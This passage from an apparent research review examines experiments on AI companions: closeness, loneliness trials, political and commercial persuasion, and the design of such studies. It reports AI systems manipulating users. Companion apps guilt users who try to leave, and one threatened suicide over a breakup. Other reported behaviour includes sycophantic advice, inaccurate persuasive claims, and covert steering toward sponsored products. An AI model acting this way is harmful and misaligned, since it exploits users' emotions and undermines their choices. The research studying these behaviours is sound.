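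The partners' answers were all written in advance, some by six students in a laboratory and the rest by Google's PaLM 2 model on behalf of six fictional students. This let the researchers show the same text to some people as a human's and to others as an AI's. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning they felt closer. The table gives average closeness, from 1 to 9, after questions on emotional subjects such as a most treasured memory. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

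| Who wrote the answers | Participant told "human" | Participant told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.5 | about 3.7 |
| People | 3.9 | about 3.7 |

When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to human partners, perhaps because the AI's answers revealed more about its characters' feelings and relationships. Labelling the partner as an AI reduced closeness whether a human or an AI had written the answers, and participants wrote shorter replies to partners they thought were AIs.

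The title of Kleinert and colleagues' paper states that AI does better "only when labelled as human". The AI's lead disappears in the right-hand column, but the test of whether the label changed that lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the data don't justify the word "only".

Comparing the rows of the table shows whether an AI or a person writes more engaging answers. But Ruth knows that her app is an AI and that her sister is not. The averages that apply to her are those for the AI's answers with the AI label (3.7) and people's answers with the human label (3.9), which are nearly the same. An experiment that disguises the AI can therefore find a large advantage that users of a companion app would never experience.

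The experiment also used pre-written answers, which can't respond to what a participant has just said, as people do in real conversations. If feeling heard is as important as De Freitas and colleagues think, a live chatbot or a live person might create more closeness than these answers did. Six students writing brief answers in a laboratory are also a narrow sample of human company.

### Getting the partner one asked for

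Even when people are told truthfully whether they are talking to an AI or a person, those assigned to a chatbot may react differently from those who chose one. Shi and colleagues analyzed data from 944 people who spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant. They found that participants rated AI support above human support only if they had wanted an AI.

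A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not participants had asked for an AI, so the chatbots didn't seem to respond differently to the two groups. In one exception to the main result, people who had wanted a human but got an AI were more satisfied than people who talked to a human, although they didn't rate the AI significantly higher on empathy or enjoyment.

Shi and colleagues also report that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI for five minutes said they would pick an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. But most of this gap arose because talking to a human made people more willing to choose a human. According to the published counts, the share preferring an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5% in the human group and rose only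 from 67.7% to 70.1% in the AI group.

(The assignment wasn't perfectly random. The software gave an AI to anyone who had waited three minutes for a human partner, and a technical error gave one batch of participants only AI partners until the researchers corrected the balance.)

Asking people for a preference and then ignoring it may also disappoint them. Some participants who wanted a human may have rated the AI lower for this reason, which wouldn't happen if they had never been offered a choice. Researchers can avoid this by first randomly dividing participants into an assignment group, where a computer assigns the activity, and a choice group, where people pick for themselves.

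Suppose the activities are talking to a chatbot and keeping a diary. In the assignment group, loneliness averages 28 with the chatbot and 30 with the diary, so the chatbot lowers it by two points. In the choice group, 40% pick the chatbot and average 26, while 60% pick the diary and average 29. Because chance created the two groups, about 40% of the people assigned a diary would also have picked the chatbot. Their average with the diary must be

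(30 − 0.6 × 29) / 0.4 = 31.5

The chatbot therefore lowers loneliness by 31.5 − 26 = 5.5 points among people who would choose it. The same calculation for everyone else gives an average of 29.3 with the chatbot, slightly worse than their 29 with the diary. An ordinary randomized trial would show only the average reduction of two points, which understates the benefit to the first group and hides the lack of benefit to the second.

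This calculation assumes that an activity works equally well whether people choose it or are randomly assigned to it. To test this, researchers can ask all participants for their preference at the start, then compare those who wanted the chatbot and chose it with those who wanted it and were randomly assigned to it. If both groups do equally well, results from assigned users who want a chatbot should apply better to people who seek one out. Real users may still differ from paid volunteers in how lonely they are and what else they could do with their evening.

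### From minutes of contact to dependence

None of these experiments measured emotional dependence, and they couldn't have done so in a single session, because people don't come to depend on a chatbot within minutes of first using it. A single session can show whether a chatbot comforts people, but not whether they will struggle to stop using it.

Quick relief could lead to dependence if a user learns that opening the app is the easiest way to stop feeling lonely. It could also get her through a bad evening and leave her more able to call her sister the next day. A 15-minute experiment couldn't distinguish these outcomes, because loneliness would fall in both cases. Feelings of closeness after one conversation are just as ambiguous, since a chatbot's early appeal can fade over weeks, while an attachment may take months to form.

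The week-long study comes a little closer to measuring dependence. If people had started to rely on the companion, they might have become lonelier between chats than the control group, and there was no clear sign of that. But the study ended on the seventh day, so it couldn't show whether participants missed the chatbot afterward.

Repeated use can at least change whom people say they want to talk to. Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial that ran alongside OpenAI's log study. The share of participants who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones. These are stated preferences, and people can prefer a chatbot without needing it. To measure dependence, researchers have to let people use a companion long enough to come to rely on it and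 then see how they manage without it.

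## Experiments on persuasion and advice

Short experiments are much better suited to measuring persuasion than emotional dependence, because a chatbot can change somebody's mind in ten minutes, while dependence can take months to develop. Some of these experiments are very large, but most use a chatbot that participants have never talked to before and never will again. In contrast, someone who asks a companion app whether to leave her job may have been confiding in it every night for months.

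### Estimating a persuasion effect

In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot that has instructions to argue for it, and rate their agreement again. A control group answers the same questions but talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as films. The persuasion effect is

effect = average rating afterwards in the persuasion group − average rating afterwards in the control group

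Suppose support for a tax on flights rises from 50 to 61 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 53 in the control group. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the two rises, which is eight points. The control group's rise could come from thinking about flights twice in one survey, or from being in a good mood after a pleasant chat.

The first rating makes the estimate more precise, and researchers often use it by fitting the equation

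rating afterwards = a + b × rating before + effect × group + error

where group is 1 for the persuasion group and 0 for the control group. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation in the second, and the researchers need only 36% as many participants. The cost is a greater risk of demand effects.

To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers question both groups again some weeks later. If the difference between the groups has shrunk from eight points to three, 38% of the effect remains. Researchers should calculate both differences using only the people who answered both surveys, because those who answer the later one may have been unusually easy or hard to persuade.

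### Elections and political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by about 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the shift was 15.2 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

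With so many participants, the researchers could also compare ways of persuading. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added 0.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. However, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

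The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the shift. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, and the main results held.

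The effects on voters were smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

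People had presumably heard so much about Harris and Trump that a chatbot could add little. In another of the team's experiments, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. The effects depend so much on the subject that a single figure for "how persuasive AI is" would mean very little. Ruth probably knows far more about her own job than most voters know about psychedelics policy, but she may be much less sure what to do.

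Changes in ratings and changes in votes are also different measures. Vargiu and Nai mention that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but a three-point shift in a rating doesn't mean that three in every hundred voters switch sides, because somebody who moves from 20 to 23 still prefers the same candidate.

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. This could have made them more resistant or more willing to play along. Users of companion apps would usually get no such warning.

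Few studies follow participants for more than a month. One exception is a University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), in which a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about legal kidney markets and free trade. Four kinds of argument shifted attitudes at first, but after seven weeks only stories still had an effect. Some overall change remained after 18 weeks. The advantage of stories needs replication, because with four kinds of argument tested at several dates, one can outlast the others by chance. Facts worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' immediate results.

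### What people choose

Since the chatbots that changed opinions most in the petition experiments weren't the ones that got the most signatures, some researchers measure choices directly.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent e-book readers browse a real catalogue and choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot, with sponsored books promoted in one of five ways.

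| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

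(The detection score is the average share of the books participants named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.)

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because only the chatbot's instructions differed. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself.

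Disclosure reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about one point, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat. But they clearly didn't eliminate the persuasive effect, since more than half still chose a sponsored book.

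Afterwards, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had generated real conviction, but most participants may not have cared much about the books, since a majority in every condition preferred the dollar. Steering people between books they value at less than a dollar is presumably easier than persuading Ruth to resign.

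The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, compared with 1.2 points among people who used the search page. This second choice is useful in any persuasion experiment because it measures whether people stand by a decision once they know how somebody influenced it.

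### When a companion won't say goodbye

A companion app's owner may care more about how long Ruth stays than about which book she buys. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

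The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye, and they recorded the app's reply. In 37% of the 1,200 farewells, the app used one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One such reply was "You're leaving already?"

Only the apps' side of these farewells was real, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit shows that commercial companions use these tactics even after very short conversations. It can't show how often actual users encounter them, because that depends on which apps people use, which characters they choose and how long they have been talking.

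Experiments with 3,300 US adults measured the effect. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after people said goodbye, such as how long they stayed and how many messages they sent, by up to 14 times. That figure is the largest of several estimates, and the baseline is low because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. If they would otherwise send 0.1 more messages on average, 14 times as many would still be only 1.4.

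According to the researchers' analysis, people mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In the final experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. How long users stay after saying goodbye is therefore a poor measure of attachment. A longer stay could even mean that a user is about to quit, although the researchers measured only the intention to do so.

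Someone who has used a companion for a year may respond differently from a paid participant. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and most also shared parts of their chat histories. Some companions coaxed users to keep talking or begged for their love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study can't estimate how common this behaviour is or how much longer it makes people stay, because the sample was small and the researchers approached some of the volunteers because they had posted publicly about their relationships. But it shows that the behaviour goes well beyond what researchers would be willing to reproduce in an experiment.

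### Following advice and benefiting from it

People usually act on personal advice after a study session ends, so researchers have to ask them later whether they followed it. Luettgau and colleagues relied on such reports in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, mentioned earlier. Researchers need two separate comparisons with a control group, one to test whether a chatbot's advice changes behaviour and another to test whether people are better off for it.

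Suppose a chatbot advises people to phone a friend they have lost touch with, and 70% report doing so within three weeks. In a control group of people who also had such a friend in mind but talked to the chatbot about films, 55% report phoning. The advice then raised the share of people who reported phoning by 15 percentage points, even though 70% of those who received it reported doing what it suggested.

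To measure the benefit of advice, researchers should compare the later well-being of everyone offered it with that of everyone in the control group. Looking only at people who followed the advice would reintroduce self-selection, since people with the energy to phone an old friend may have been doing better anyway.

Real benefits can be very hard to detect by comparing group averages. If a phone call raises well-being by 0.4 SD, but only 15% of people make one because of the advice, the average gain is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 SD. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial that finds no benefit from a single conversation may therefore have missed a substantial benefit to a few people, or a similar harm.

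*Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted a chatbot's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

### When the chatbot agrees

An AI companion can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Tailored to you* reports that Cheng and colleagues found language models' advice more sycophantic than people's. In follow-up experiments, they found that sycophantic advice could reduce participants' intentions to behave considerately in conflicts with others.

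The usual formula, which compares average ratings, can miss the influence of a chatbot that reinforces what people already believe. Suppose people who have quarrelled with a relative rate how far they were in the right, from 0 to 100. Half begin at 70 and half at 30, and a sycophantic chatbot moves them to 78 and 22. Everyone has become more certain, but the average is still 50, so the measured persuasion effect is zero.

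Researchers should instead measure how far each person moves in the direction they already leaned, which here is eight points. They also need a comparison group whose chatbot discusses the quarrel without taking sides. If people in that group move two points further in their original direction just from talking it over, sycophancy accounts for the other six.

A stronger belief or a weaker intention to apologise, measured minutes after a conversation, doesn't show what happens to the relationship. A participant might feel completely vindicated and still phone her sister the next morning. Longer trials can better test whether repeated sycophancy affects people's relationships.

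### Does warmth add influence?

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether people listen more to a chatbot that is friendly and knows something about them. The study gave 407 UK adults a scenario about an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Participants read an assessment by experts, decided whether to approve the budget the experts recommended, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts.

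The assistant gave every participant the same counterarguments in one of four styles. Its tone was either neutral or warm (with greetings, praise and emojis), and it either did or didn't use analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and analogies alone each made the reduction about seven points smaller. When the assistant used both, the reduction was 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

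This is fairly weak evidence that plain assistants persuade best. The p-values for the two seven-point differences were about 0.03, and the study was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Neither difference remained significant after adjustment for the length and readability of the answers. However, warmth and analogies changed both length and readability, so the adjustment could have removed part of a real effect.

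Style made no detectable difference to decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that warmth makes a chatbot more influential, though it doesn't show that warmth makes it less influential either.

Yazan and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to be persuaded by an AI assistant than by an expert. Their experiment can't show this, because the assistant always came after the experts, and participants could question only the assistant. A fair test would reverse the order for half the participants, or have a human expert give the counterarguments.

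A charity experiment likewise found that what people think of a chatbot may be a poor guide to what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality changed how people felt and what they thought of it, but not their decisions about donating. Participants found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them. With about 45 people per chatbot, the experiment could have missed quite large differences in donations.

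In both experiments, participants interacted with the chatbot only once. Emojis from an unfamiliar assistant are a very weak proxy for a relationship with a companion that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it.

### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, comes closer to testing the effect of a relationship. The researchers analysed data from 992 people who discussed human relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another had information from a survey the participant had completed, and a third had neither.

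Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to accept its advice, but the closeness may not have caused the willingness. Both could have risen because people found the chatbot increasingly useful, because the topic changed each day, or because they grew used to the questions. Everyone took part for five days, so no group met the chatbot for the first time on day five.

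Comparing the three versions of the chatbot can't show whether closeness increases influence, because people felt about equally close to all of them. A trial can test this only if one condition produces more closeness than another.

Personalisation made people less willing to accept advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. This also happened with the version that used memory, even though it had nothing to remember yet. That version had the same instructions on how to personalise its replies as the survey version, so the researchers suggest that those instructions may explain the difference. Part of the apparent effect of being known by a chatbot may therefore come from how a chatbot talks when it has instructions to seem personal.

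After the fifth session, the researchers tested behaviour with a task about unusual uses for a household object, in which the AI made some impossible suggestions. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than others. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17), but this result was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran.

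None of the experiments in this section measured how persuasive a chatbot is after people have used it for weeks, so they don't show whether an emotional bond gives a companion more influence than a new chatbot would have.

### A trial that could answer the question

Researchers could randomly assign people to use one of two chatbots for four weeks. One would try to build a relationship by asking about the person's life, remembering the answers and expressing affection. The other would be equally capable and available but would do none of these things. At the end, both would make the same harmless recommendation in the same words.

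For example, the researchers could offer to give five pounds to one of two reputable charities and let each participant choose which. The chatbot would recommend whichever charity a computer had picked at random. If the recommendation had no influence, 50% of people would choose the recommended charity, even if one charity were much more popular. Any excess over 50% would be the persuasion effect.

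A third group would use the relationship-building chatbot for four weeks but hear the recommendation from a new chatbot with a different name and no memory of them. A fourth group would use the plain chatbot and then hear the recommendation from the new one. With this fourth group, researchers could separate the effect of a bond from that of familiarity. The percentages in this table are invented.

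| Chatbot used for four weeks | Follow the familiar chatbot | Follow a new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-building | 68% | 60% |
| Plain | 62% | 58% |

Four weeks of relationship-building adds six percentage points to a familiar chatbot's total influence (68% compared with 62%). Some of this could come from a general increase in people's trust of chatbots. The right-hand column measures that general increase. People who had used the relationship-building chatbot were two percentage points more likely to follow advice from a chatbot they had never used.

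Along the top row, everybody has had the same four weeks, so the eight-point difference comes from hearing the recommendation from the familiar chatbot instead of a new one. Some of this is simply familiarity, which adds four points even when the chatbot is plain. What the bond adds beyond familiarity is

(68 − 60) − (62 − 58) = 4 percentage points

Detecting the six-point difference would take about 1,000 people in each group, which is feasible, since the trial by Kirk and colleagues began with nearly 2,000. Detecting the four-point difference between differences would take about 4,600 in each of the four groups. Researchers could reduce that number by having each person make ten small choices during the final week. About 460 people per group would be enough if each person's choices were unrelated to one another, but the study would need more because some people tend to follow every recommendation.

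The analysis should include everyone assigned to a chatbot, including those who stopped using it. Restricting it to people who became attached could bias the results, because attachment is a post-treatment variable and people who bond easily with chatbots may be easier to persuade in general. The researchers should still measure closeness before the recommendation to check whether the two chatbots produced different levels of it. If closeness was equal, as in the Google DeepMind trial, finding no difference in persuasion would not show whether bonds make people easier to persuade.

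Using identical words removes differences in how well the chatbots argue, but a companion that has been affectionate for a month might sound odd if it suddenly recommended a charity in neutral language. Researchers could randomly give half of each group a warm version of the recommendation and see whether the results change.

### Consent and debriefing

Participants can't give fully informed consent to this trial, because telling them that the researchers were studying their response to one recommendation would bias the result. But the researchers could tell them beforehand that the chatbot might try to build a relationship with them and make suggestions on the researchers' behalf, and ask them to agree to learn the remaining details only at the end.

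The recommendation carries little risk, but four weeks of relationship-building could leave some people attached to a chatbot that the researchers then take away. The researchers should therefore exclude people in crisis, let anyone stop at any time without losing the pay they have earned, and monitor the conversations for signs of distress. Pilots also help protect participants. In a two-day pilot, the Google DeepMind team noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before the main trial.

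At the end, the researchers should tell each participant which chatbot they used and why it made its recommendation, then let them change their choice of charity, much as Salvi and colleagues let people reconsider their books. They should also debrief people who dropped out and let everyone have their data deleted, as the Google DeepMind team did. Some participants may be hurt to learn that a companion they grew fond of was following a script, so the researchers should offer them someone to talk to and contact them again a few weeks later.

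## Trials that assign weeks of use or take AI away

Researchers who use a randomized trial to study emotional dependence or the loss of friendships have to change people's habits for weeks or months. They can ask people to talk to a chatbot every day or pay existing users to stop using AI. In both kinds of trial, the result depends heavily on what the comparison group does.

### Word games, diaries and fellow students

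Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both groups had similar daily routines and the same pay, so simply being in a study or spending time on a screen couldn't explain a difference between them. After three weeks, the researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, which they measured with questions such as whether people felt they belonged in their community.

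A null result from a trial with about 90 people in each group rules out only fairly large effects. Such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 SD, or about 0.25 SD if the researchers adjust for a starting score that correlates at 0.8 with the final one. Either way, it would probably miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with other people. They think this may be cause for concern, but their measure of impact ignores direction. Participants rated the effect of the chats from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers used the distance from 4. Someone who answered 6 and someone who answered 2 would both score 2, so a greater impact could be entirely good.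 The researchers also didn't randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so the link may arise because people who are quick to see a mind in a chatbot are also quick to report that it affected them.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li et al., 2026), 296 first-semester university students were split between a chatbot group and two comparison groups for two weeks. The first group texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, the second texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote a short diary entry each day. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. According to PsyPost, those who texted Sam exchanged eight to ten messages a day with it but ended up as lonely as those who wrote one sentence a day in a diary.

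UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students did have less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. If the study had measured only mood, Sam would have looked like a success. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The researchers suggest that people may need to care for somebody, as well as feel cared for, to become less lonely.

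A simpler possible explanation is that the human pairs met in person at the start, as Lila Metko's summary on BrainPost mentions. A student who has met a classmate and may run into them again has the beginnings of a friendship. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with a new acquaintance, rather than just an AI's texts with a person's. That comparison would be useful to a university choosing between offering newcomers a chatbot and pairing them up. To isolate the effect of the texting, researchers could have every student meet a classmate once before randomly assigning whom they text.

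### Usual life as the comparison

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial of assigned use. A randomly chosen half of a sample of French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 people. Those asked to chat ended up lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

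The researchers set out their analysis in advance in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*. They planned to compare everyone assigned to chat with everyone assigned to carry on as usual, whether or not people did as they were asked. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps the two groups comparable, but it dilutes the effect of the chats if many people ignore the instruction. For example, if the instruction raises the share of people who chat daily from 10% to 60%, and raises average loneliness by 0.05 SD, the average effect on those who chatted because of it is

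0.05 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.10 SD

This calculation assumes that the instruction affects loneliness only through the chats. In the French trial, the calculation also relies on participants' own counts of how many days they chatted, because the researchers had no access to the conversations.

The team expected to be able to detect an effect as small as 0.06 SD, or about 0.05 points on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale described earlier, so a statistically significant rise in loneliness could be small.

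Because the trial compared AI use with usual life, it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily self-examination. The French participants spent time every day discussing their experiences, feelings, goals and concerns with the AI. The analysis plan lists rumination as one way the chats could do harm, and Louis Fréget made a similar suggestion to Fortune. But people who wrote about their worries in a diary every day for a month might also ruminate, and the trial had no such group.

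Participants also knew which group they were in. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the result, because it would probably have led them to report benefits from conversations they enjoyed. But some may have expected AI to isolate them, and that could have biased their answers, including their reports of eating dinner alone. Many would never have chosen to confide in a chatbot, and people who want one might fare better, as they did in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

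| Trial | Chatbot group | Comparison group | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano, 21 days | Replika | Word games | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues, 14 days | Supportive chatbot | One-sentence diary | About the same in both groups |
| Li and colleagues, 14 days | Supportive chatbot | Fellow student | Fell only with the fellow student |
| Fréget and colleagues, 28 days | AI tool of their choice | Usual life | Higher in the chatbot group |
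| Fang and colleagues, 28 days | ChatGPT with voice | ChatGPT with text | No significant difference |

These results may not contradict each other. The trials of Replika and Sam had fewer than 100 people per group, so they could easily have missed an effect that a trial with 12,000 people would detect. They also compared the chatbot with other daily tasks, whereas the French trial compared it with no task.

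### One trial, two analyses

The last row of the table covers a trial that Fang and colleagues ran at MIT with OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, which made nine combinations. People used it for about five minutes a day, or roughly two and a half hours over the trial. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can show whether voice is better than text, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

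In the first version of Fang and colleagues' results, published in March 2025, voice appeared to have benefits over text. Phang and colleagues, who analysed ChatGPT's usage logs alongside the trial, summarised this as better emotional well-being with voice "when controlling for usage duration". The abstract of the October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of any of the assigned conditions.

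The phrase about usage duration is the key to the difference. In simplified form, the March analysis used an equation like

loneliness at the end = a + b × loneliness at the start + effect × voice + c × daily minutes + error

An analysis can include people's loneliness at the start of the trial because it was already fixed when they were assigned to voice or text. Daily minutes are a post-treatment variable. People talked for about 4.4 minutes a day with text and between 5.6 and 6.2 minutes with the two voices, so the assignment seems to have changed how long they talked.

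Controlling for minutes compares voice users with text users who talked for equally long, but these two sets of people are no longer comparable. In this invented trial, voice makes conversations longer, but neither voice nor longer conversations affect loneliness. Each group has 100 people, all equally lonely at the start. During the trial, half of each group has a bad month, which makes them want to talk more and leaves them with a loneliness score of 3.0. Everyone else scores 2.0.

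| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 70 people, 25 with a bad month: average 2.36 | 30 people, 5 with a bad month: average 2.17 |
| Long conversations | 30 people, 25 with a bad month: average 2.83 | 70 people, 45 with a bad month: average 2.64 |
| Everyone | 100 people, 50 with a bad month: average 2.50 | 100 people, 50 with a bad month: average 2.50 |

The two groups are equally lonely overall, which is the correct result. But voice users are 0.19 points less lonely both among people with short conversations and among people with long ones. A regression that controls for conversation length would therefore estimate that voice reduces loneliness by 0.19 points.

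This happens because text users needed a stronger reason to talk for a long time. Nearly all the text users who talked for a long time were having a bad month, whereas many voice users did so just because voice made it easy. Adjusting for loneliness measured at the start wouldn't help, since the bad month came later.

The mistake can also hide real effects. If voice drew people into longer conversations that kept them from seeing friends, comparing people who talked for equally long would miss that harm. Economists call a variable like conversation length a "bad control" in this case.

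The real trial met one of the conditions for this bias, because people talked for longer with voice, but that doesn't show how much of the apparent benefit in the March version was bias. Random assignment justifies comparing the assigned groups, so the October result should replace the March one. It hasn't fully done so. When 404 Media covered Li and colleagues' trial in 2026, it still quoted the March finding that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness".

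The October version doesn't show that voice and text have identical effects either. With about 327 people per mode, the trial could have missed differences smaller than roughly 0.2 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. Its results also cover only people who talked for a few minutes a day.

### Why heavy users did worse

Fang and colleagues report in both versions of the paper that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. This finding attracted a lot of attention, but it is correlational even though the study was a randomized trial, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot.

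In the invented table, for example, people with long conversations are 0.48 points lonelier than people with short ones within both the text group and the voice group. A bad month caused both the long conversations and the loneliness, and talking for longer had no effect on how lonely anyone was.

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the March findings that the link between extended use and worse outcomes is a correlation. But it also says that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage". This sounds like a result of random assignment, although "especially with heavy usage" compares people by how much they chose to talk.

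Within the trial, the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is about as informative as one from a four-week panel survey with good records of use. It could still help a company decide which users to check on, even if heavy use doesn't cause the worse outcomes. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk to the AI for five minutes a day and others for thirty, and then compare everyone assigned to each amount.

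### Two weeks without AI

Trials that assign AI use mostly study people in the first weeks of a new routine. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, report a Stanford-led trial that took AI away from people who already used it regularly. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

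Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported a larger increase in how often they saw others in person (0.18 SD) and in social support (0.10 SD). Their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly, and they didn't work noticeably more or less.

The abstract also states that giving up AI significantly increased the time people spent socialising. However, the average increase over the two weeks was 0.13 SD and not statistically significant (p = 0.077), though the gap between the groups grew significantly over time.

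Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of these people, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think that AI had replaced small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In 7.7% of the written comments from the two-week group, participants mentioned turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42.3% of the comments described little or no change in their social lives.

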